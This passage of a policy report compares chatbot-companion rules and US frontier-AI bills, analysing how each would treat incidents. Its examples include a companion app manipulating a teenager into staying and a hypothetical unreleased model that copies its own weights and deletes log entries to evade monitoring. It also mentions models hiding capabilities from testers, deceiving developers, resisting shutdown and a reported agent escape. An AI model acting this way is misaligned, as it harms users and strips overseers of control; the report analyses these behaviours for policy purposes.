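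Senator Marsha Blackburn has included a GUARD Act in a much longer Senate draft whose full title has the initials "TRUMP AMERICA AI". The draft would also require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users of any age. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would set the minimum safeguards.

| Rule | Status | Notice that it is AI | Self-harm | Age checks | Manipulation and dependence |
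|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Signed 13 October 2025; in force | Where users could be misled; every three hours for known minors | Published protocol; crisis referrals | None required | No specific duty |
| New York S3008C | Passed 2025; in force | Reminders to users | Detection; crisis referrals | None required | No specific duty |
| New York S9051B | Signed 28 October 2026; applies from 1 January 2027 | Chatbot may not pose as human to minors | Chatbot may not encourage it in minors | Required | Bans flattery, emotional appeals and claimed relationships for minors |
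| China's Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | To all users; usage reminder every two hours | Intervention; call to guardian or emergency contact | Providers must identify minors | Bans causing dependence, manipulation and obstructing exit, at any age |
| GUARD Act | Senate bill; committee approved it 30 April 2026 | At the start of each conversation | Criminal penalties for pushing minors towards it | Required for companion chatbots | Bans companion chatbots for minors |

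### One more thing before bed

Suppose a 15-year-old tells her companion app that she is going to sleep, and it replies that it has one more thing to say. In California, the operator may have to remind her that she is talking to a machine, but the app can send the reply. In New York, a court would have to decide whether the reply is an emotional appeal. "Please don't leave, I need you" would clearly be one, and would probably also count as acting abandoned in Oregon and Washington. The app's actual reply is milder because it only provokes curiosity, so it might be allowed in all three of those states, though this tactic worked better than pleading in the experiment. The GUARD Act would prevent her from having the app.

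China's exit rule fits her case best because she asked to leave and the app kept the conversation going. An official would not have to classify the message or look into its motive. The rule would protect her father in the same way. None of the American state laws specifically bans manipulating him, so he would have to rely on general consumer law, or on Blackburn's duty of care if Congress passed it and he could show harm.

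All these rules are hard to apply to products that become companions by accident. A student may start with a study bot and end up confiding in it every evening. China excludes educational tools only as long as they do not offer continuing emotional interaction, but the provider may not notice when such interaction begins. Conversely, California and China would exempt the furniture shop's assistant in Lyon from their companion rules as customer service, however skilfully it exploited a buyer's fears.

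### Does it help to know that it is a machine?

A notice that a chatbot is an AI only prevents people from mistaking it for a person. This helps against romance scams and fake therapists, but the evidence that it protects against manipulation is poor. Everyone who talked to Jessie knew that it was an AI companion, yet its replies still kept them talking. Participants apologised to it and offered to come back later, as though it might be hurt.

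This does not prove that notices are useless. De Freitas and colleagues had no comparison group of people who thought Jessie was human, so the effect might have been larger without the disclosure. The 2026 experiments with debaters did not test disclosure either. A proper test would give people the same messages from the same chatbot and tell only half of them that it was a chatbot.

Notices may do little for companion apps in particular, because people download these apps wanting an AI companion and already know they are talking to an AI. Break reminders might work differently, by giving users a natural point to stop, but a reminder after three hours comes late for a child who was trying to leave after ten minutes.

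### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects emotional, one-sided and even much false speech. Courts are most suspicious of laws that single out speech because of its content, and New York's new law does this by forbidding flattery or opinions that a chatbot presents as its own. A company could argue that the state is deciding which sentences the company may publish. Users have a claim too, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and rejected the argument that games lose protection because they are interactive.

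Critics also expect companies to remove more than the law requires. Senator Rand Paul made this argument when he blocked the Kids Online Safety Act, a broader bill on online platforms, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposes that bill on First Amendment grounds, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. A chatbot company facing criminal fines over self-harm might refuse to discuss it at all, even with a teenager looking for help. Vague wording makes this more likely, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says important definitions in the revised GUARD Act are still unclear, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots Amid Fears Big Tech*.

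Defenders can argue that governments have long punished fraud and misleading advertising, so the First Amendment should not prevent a fine when a chatbot falsely tells a subscriber that it will die unless he renews. This argument does not cover "one more thing", which may be true. Some defenders would add that regulating a chatbot's output silences nobody, because a chatbot has no opinions to express. But developers choose how their models talk, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what the models say.

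Regulating what the product does is a better answer than regulating what it says. A duty to end the session on request is much like a duty to provide a working cancel button, and it applies whatever the tone of the chatbot's reply. Required notices are also fairly safe from legal challenge, because courts usually allow governments to require short factual statements to customers. The difficulty for American legislators is that the duties that survive most easily in court include the ones that do least about manipulation. The duty to end a session on request is an exception, but legislators have mostly ignored it so far.

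China's legislators have no such constraint. Article 8 of their text bans manipulation in the same list that bans harming the nation's honour and departing from socialist core values, which gives critics some support. Just Security says the US should treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right but does not recommend copying the Chinese system.

### The privacy objection to age checks

To keep children out of an app, a company has to check adults' ages too. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked senators to reject the GUARD Act partly because it would lead to large-scale collection of identity documents. Senator Alex Padilla (not the state senator who wrote California's law) voted for the bill but had concerns about data security. The security risk is greater for companion apps because users tell them about their health, marriages and sexual fantasies.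 A leak that linked those conversations to passports would be far more damaging than a leaked shopping history.

Age checks may not work well. China's real-name system gives companies there a far better starting point than American companies have, but minors get around it by registering with an adult's number. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, considers age verification an ineffective idea borrowed from social media rules and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls also have critics. Mullin (2026), writing for the EFF in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to another federal bill.

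The GUARD Act's supporters can reply, in part, that a company could rely on information the user has already given to a bank, an operating system or an app store, so it might never need to see a passport. The committee also limited the requirement to companion chatbots, so people could still use an ordinary search assistant without proving their age. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, but that ruling depended on material that minors have no right to see, and most conversations with a companion don't involve such material.

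California avoids compulsory age checks by giving extra protection only to users whom the operator knows to be minors, but this gives operators a reason not to find out users' ages. Checking for dependence raises a similar difficulty, because a Chinese provider required to notice when a user is becoming addicted must monitor the user's behavior and emotions. A rule that chatbots must let every user leave when they say goodbye would require neither identity documents nor psychological profiles.

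## What do American laws and bills on the most advanced models require?

Besides rules for chatbots that act as friends, American legislators have written rules for companies that train the most capable models, whatever products use them. California tried first, in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the state's current law, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A report for the governor then emphasised transparency and reporting, and Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53, his next bill, along those lines, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Center for AI Safety called the result a "weaker sequel" in *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

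### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report when it releases the model, including details such as the model's supported languages and intended uses. If the developer's revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight.

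California law lets each company decide what counts as too dangerous. For example, a company's framework might promise extra safeguards once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a nerve agent. If the next model can guide a novice through only most of the steps, the company can release it without those safeguards and still comply. The company can also change the threshold, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

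For each new model, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though it need not involve any. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law exempts these internal-use summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records act, so the public cannot request them. From January 2027, the office must produce an anonymised yearly report on incidents.

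The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It protects employees who report dangers. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

California requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. An analysis for the California Assembly lists this condition among the amendments that narrowed the bill before it passed.

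New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the version Governor Hochul and legislators agreed on in December 2025, large developers must publish their safety protocols, much as in California, but have only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. Without audits, a company that promises a test in its framework and then skips it may never be found out.

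Two California bills from 2025 concern AI auditors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest.

### The FRONTIER Act

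Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates it to June, probably because Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier draft that month.

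The July text would require more of larger companies. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million over the previous three years and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also need a published framework that meets federal minimum requirements and an annual independent audit. If its revenue was above $5 billion and its spending at least $10 billion, it would also need a licensed "independent verification organization".

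The auditor would check whether the company followed its framework, and the verification organisation would judge whether the framework was good enough. The think tank FAI emphasises this difference in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. For example, a framework might require two weeks of tests to see whether a model can help with biological weapons. If the company stopped after one week, the auditor would report it. If the company ran the tests for both weeks but they needed three months, the auditor would have nothing to report, and the verification organisation would have to object.

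The verification organisation would see the company's unredacted records. It would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the organisation would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether those fixes are enough. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

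The standard it would apply is looser than it sounds. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm:

expected harm = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

This model passes easily on a simple comparison of expected values. The bill does not prescribe a formula, so a verifier could give disasters extra weight, but the company could object that the bill does not require this. The test also leaves out who gains and who loses, and the people at risk may get little of the $50 billion.

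The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. An order would normally also apply to models that the company makes by fine-tuning the suspended one, so the company could not avoid it by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

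On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill that would let stronger state laws stand, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December.

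### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require some companies to have the technical ability to stop an AI system from running, cut off particular users and shut it down altogether. It would apply to companies that offer a system to others if the system took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year.

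The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls after any of four kinds of incident: interference with a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in economic damage, a system hiding its capabilities or actions from its monitors, or a loss of control. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

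A kill switch works only on copies that the company controls, so a developer that has published its model's weights could not shut down copies that others have downloaded. The bill leaves this problem to the department, which must consider how companies release weights when it updates the definitions.

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover a case like the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents got out. But OpenAI could reasonably reply that the incident happened during "other structured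 testing", which the bill does not define.

### A model that copies itself at night

Suppose a large developer is using an unreleased model to write software. One night the model copies its own weights to a rented server and deletes the record of the copying from its activity log. An engineer discovers this the next morning, and nobody has been hurt.

In California, neither the copying nor the loss of control is a reportable incident, because no one was injured. The deleted entry might be, because the model deceived its developer during ordinary work to get around monitoring. The company would have to report it only if it concluded that the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it would then have 15 days to tell the state.

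Under the FRONTIER Act, the copying alone would be enough to require a report. The bill uses most of California's list of incidents, but it would count stolen weights and loss of control even if no one was killed or injured. The company would have to report the incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

The AI Kill Switch Act describes this behaviour better than either of the others. Its definition of loss of control includes a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, and it separately covers concealment. However, the bill targets systems that a company offers to others, so the developer could argue that it does not cover an unreleased model. An episode that would be an emergency in a product could therefore fall outside the bill if it happened in a laboratory, even though the model is equally capable in both.

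### Drafts from Senator Warner and Anthropic

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a SAFE AI Act as part of a policy framework in July 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, it would create a process for testing and verifying models under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Researchers write such software to find weaknesses before criminals do, so the ban would need an exception for them.

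A House discussion draft has the same name. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the federal proposals, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The Commerce Secretary could get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other provisions would start only after 18 months. Another new bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

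Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The draft develops a framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A company with no sales could therefore be covered because of its spending, whereas California's heavier duties depend on revenue.

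These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review them regularly. Those evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The list, as Baker Botts gives it, omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which California includes.

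The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and the company go to court afterwards. Anthropic would have the court review come before the Secretary acts. If a model were helping someone release a pathogen that afternoon, even a quick hearing could take too long. But an administration with a grudge against a company would be tempted to abuse a power to switch off its main product overnight, and involving a judge first would make that harder. The FRONTIER Act's short time limits and hearing give some of the same protection, but only after the model is off.

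### The White House Accord

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. The accord focuses on measures such as internal and external safety auditors, the Associated Press reports, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The White House's "SI Force" has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues.

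A White House deadline puts pressure on companies that want the administration's goodwill. But if a company misses the deadline, or hires an auditor and ignores the findings, the accord doesn't allow regulators to fine it or courts to make it comply. A company that publicly claimed to have passed an audit it had failed might face a case under other laws for deceiving consumers. The next president could also drop the accord without asking Congress.

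| Measure | Scope | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | New model, internal use, incident | Published framework and reports; incident reports within 15 days | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | New model, incident | Published safety protocols; incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
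| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Three tiers by computation, revenue and spending | New model, internal use, incident, imminent risk | Framework, audits, outside verification; incident reports within 72 hours | Commerce Department; federal and state Attorneys General | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | House bill; under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems with over $100 million of computing and $500 million revenue | Covered incident | Ability to shut down; incident reports within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order | House bill; in committee |
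| Anthropic's draft | Very large models; $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending, in the June framework | New model, incident, imminent risk | Tests, published plans, outside evaluation, incident reports | Commerce Department, through a federal judge for halts | Not public | Private draft |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Signature | Internal and external auditors | None | None | Signed September 2026; voluntary |

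### What Congress has done with the bills

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act appears to have had a committee or floor vote in November or early December. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The hearings in early December were about Nvidia's chief executive and chips that may have gone to China, not these bills.

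Lieu wants his bill to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January. After that, the sponsors of both bills would have to reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues report that Lieu will be in the Democratic leadership in the next Congress, and that House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to work on legislation.

Democrats still cannot pass a bill over Trump's veto without Republican votes. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. With 259 and 56 seats, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that in September Trump dismissed the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", so he might veto a bill that addresses that risk.

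### Why persuading the public mostly falls outside

These measures do little about manipulation, because most of their duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. In SB 53, that definition covers only the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades control; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The FRONTIER Act repeats this definition almost word for word and adds help with cyber weapons.

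If the political consultancy with 50,000 fake accounts worked on an American election, it could deceive ten million voters without killing anyone or taking anyone's property, and lying to voters is not on the list of crimes. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has to assess this danger for the AI Office, but can leave it out of the framework it publishes in California. If a companion chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, the developer could argue that these were separate incidents and that the chatbot's conduct was neither murder nor assault.

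Fraud has a better chance of being covered, because the list includes theft by false pretense. Suppose an AI agent that nobody supervises poses as a bank and persuades 500,000 people to transfer $2,500 each:

500,000 × $2,500 = $1.25 billion

This is above the threshold if a court treats the whole campaign as one incident. If a gang directs the agent instead, the theft no longer qualifies because there is human oversight, even though the victims are deceived in the same way and lose the same amount.

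Manipulation can also be part of another item on the list. For example, a model might help terrorists build a weapon by manipulating a laboratory technician into giving them a pathogen. The law would then apply because of the weapon, regardless of how the model helped them get the pathogen.

SB 53 has one narrow rule on deception by a model. It requires developers to report a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. The rule exempts evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour, but a developer could still have to report a model that falsified its logs during a test of its coding skills, because that test was not designed to make it deceive anyone.

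The rule doesn't cover honest persuasion. If a model got more access by giving its engineers accurate arguments, it would not have deceived anyone, even if the access led to disaster. The rule also applies only when the model deceives its developer. The FRONTIER Act copies this wording even though it relies heavily on outside verifiers, so deceiving a verifier might not be a reportable incident unless the model also deceived the company. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by covering concealment from any "monitoring or shutdown mechanism", though not during structured tests.

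Companies don't know how to set a danger level for manipulation of the public, and American courts would closely scrutinize a law that restricted political speech. These are reasons to keep such manipulation out of these laws, but they count little against a duty to run tests and publish the results. California could add mass manipulation to the risks that a framework must address without forbidding any speech, though a company would probably still challenge the duty in court.

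### Whether the paperwork makes anyone safer

A developer can comply with SB 53 by writing documents, which critics doubt will prevent disasters. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Without regular inspections, a company that skips a test and doesn't disclose this may not be caught.

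Before SB 53, a company could abandon its safety policy when a competitor released a better model. Now California can sue a company for breaking its own published framework, and employees who know about the breach have legal protection. This is an improvement, but it favors companies that promise less. A company that completes nine of the ten difficult tests it promised has broken the law, even though it did more than a company that complied by promising and completing three easy ones.

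Illinois's audits and the FRONTIER Act's annual audit would catch the missing tenth test. Only federal minimum requirements or a verifier who judges the framework itself would address the three easy tests. Hashim and colleagues say Trahan's revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend largely on how strict the verifiers were.

The July text also omits the whistleblower protection that was in the earlier draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the bill invites reports from any member of the public, but that an employee who submits one could be fired for it. This seems easy to fix, since the sponsors could restore their earlier wording.

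### Who writes the rules and who pays the auditor

AI companies have helped write the rules for their industry. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic's draft followed in the autumn. A company that helps choose the thresholds can favor ones it already meets, or ones that will burden a rival more.

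The common worry that large firms want rules because small firms cannot afford them does not fit these measures well. California reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the FRONTIER Act as focusing on the largest developers (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would have no duties under that bill. A growing developer might still hesitate to cross a threshold, but by then it would be spending at least $1 billion on AI over three years and could pay an auditor.

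A better reason to worry is that the FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their own verifiers. A verifier known to be strict might lose customers, so verifiers would have reason to please developers, much as credit rating agencies did with the banks whose products they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

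The bill includes safeguards against some of this. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Commerce Department could revoke their licences if models they had approved proved unsafe. For the annual audits, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that supports mandatory audits, praised the auditing provisions but asked for further improvements, according to Capitol Releases. These safeguards would help most with outright conflicts of interest, and less with verifiers who are lenient because they want to be hired again next year. That is an argument for having the government assign verifiers or do the testing itself, but it would then need enough skilled staff, whom AI companies can usually pay more.

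### How much a violation costs

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the companies subject to SB 53's main duties. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%. The EU's maximum fine for the same developer would be 3%, or $600 million. A fine on California's scale gives a developer little reason to write an honest risk assessment if doing so would delay a profitable release by a month.

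Daily fines, however, could add up to $365 million under the FRONTIER Act for a company that refused for a year to publish its framework. Defying an emergency order under the same act for a year could cost $3.65 billion, and defying a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act for a year could cost $7.3 billion. The FRONTIER Act would also let Attorneys General ask a court to order compliance, so a company could not just pay the fines and keep breaking the law.

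Daily fines work best when the violation is ongoing and known, as with a missing framework. A company that hides an incident will probably pay nothing until someone finds out. Large fines may even give a company that has already missed the deadline more reason to hide the incident, because each day of delay adds to the fine it would face for confessing. The AI Kill Switch Act deals with this partly by requiring the department, when setting the fine, to consider whether the company came forward voluntarily. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for late incident reports has no such provision, so enforcement would depend more on auditors and employees willing to speak up.

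## Should some AI systems not be built at all?

Most American laws and bills on advanced models assume that companies will keep building them, and try to ensure that they do so carefully. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would instead ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose this, but scientists had made similar appeals before. In March 2023, more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A later statement, whose signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers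 can build it safely.

### A definition that changed in three weeks

Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, before releasing its text. Their one-page summary published that day, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition also covers any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

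The bill Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September has a narrower definition than the summary. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that, under the bill's text, a system must exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' press release, available as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, also uses "exceeds" where the summary had "match or exceed", and it omits the phrase about easy modification.

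These changes could decide whether a product on the market is legal. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the summary, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If he was right, the summary's definition would probably have covered Astra, but the bill's definition requires more than equalling people.

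Both definitions leave open which people the system has to outperform. Suppose officials test a model on 100 kinds of mental work, and it does better than an average adult on 70 of them but better than a trained specialist on only 30. If the standard is the average adult, the model exceeds human performance on most tasks and would be illegal to build, but it would be legal if the standard is a specialist.

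The disempowerment test doesn't depend on this choice, but nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity by letting it try, so officials would have to judge from lesser abilities. The bill lists these as "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, modifying the system's own functions, and deceiving humans.

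Of the characteristics the bill lists, deception is the closest to manipulation, but sources disagree about how the bill would treat systems with these characteristics. Roll Call reports that Casar described a ban on them, while Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary lists self-modification as a warning sign. A ban on the mere capacity to deceive would outlaw nearly every chatbot on sale, because any chatbot that can write a swindler's lines for a play is able to deceive. If deception is only a warning sign, officials would have to look more closely at a system that deceives people, which seems much more sensible.

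### The pause, the department and the penalties

The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 operations or more. That threshold matches the EU's for systemic risk and is a tenth of California's, so the pause would reach many models that nobody considers superintelligent. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. Work on small medical models could continue, but a hospital that relies on a large general-purpose model might wait a long time for a better version.

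The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one to the public. They would also need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. This licensing system would be much stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't require companies to get permission before they start training.

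The pause has no end date, so its length would depend largely on the president, who would nominate the head of the department. A president who disliked AI could leave posts empty and keep the pause going for years. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his administration would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He could quickly fill the posts with people who would write weak rules. The bill provides for an advisory board of scientists, but the board couldn't overrule the secretary.

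The department would monitor systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as defeating shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Removal is difficult because it may also damage useful abilities. A model uses much the same skill to find a hole in a bank's network as it does to help the bank close it. Developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests instead, but anyone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the refusals with further training. The model might also hide an ability while officials are testing for it.

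The sponsors' materials don't settle which systems a company could keep after removing a dangerous ability. The 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a ban that covers systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". In the summary from the same day, the agency would remove that ability. A developer that found it in a model would need to know whether to retrain the model or delete it.

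A developer of superintelligence would have to destroy it under the department's supervision, which in practice means deleting every copy of the weights. Deleting files is easy, but it is hard to prove that no employee, customer or thief has kept a copy. If the developer had already published the weights, the department could do little.

Anyone who violated or tried to get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action that forces it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Companies could not simply pay and continue operating, as they could with a $1 million fine in California. But American courts can strike down a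 criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and an engineer facing prison could argue that the ban didn't specify which humans her model was not allowed to surpass. The 10^25 threshold would be much easier to enforce because she could calculate in advance whether a training run would cross it.

The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reported in September that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The sponsors wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers in November. Democrats did win both, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, and Trump could still veto it.

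### Bills that would stop something smaller

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make testing a condition of release. According to CongressDocket, it covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and aims to base regulation on empirical tests. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme, which would collect data on how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, significant erosion of civil liberties or markets, and "scheming behavior". A summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn describes a similar programme in her draft AI legislation, with a duty to hand over information about a system on request.

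The bill's condition on release does not cover internal use. According to the text on Congress.wiki, a developer "deploys" a system when it releases, sells or otherwise provides access to it outside its own custody, including by publishing it as open source. A company could therefore use an untested model internally for a year without deploying it. If the model escaped during that time, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the condition would not have prevented the escape.

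Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has announced a bill on models that improve themselves. Casar says his own bill also targets this process, known as recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Such a rule regulates an activity, so officials don't have to measure intelligence. But the phrase "without human input" is ambiguous. Suppose a model writes the code for its successor and an engineer approves each change. If she reads every line at first, later skims, and eventually approves everything without reading it, it is hard to say when the human input ended.

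Sanders also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. It covers any site where a company develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that either is designed to allow 20 kilowatts or more for a single server rack or uses liquid cooling.

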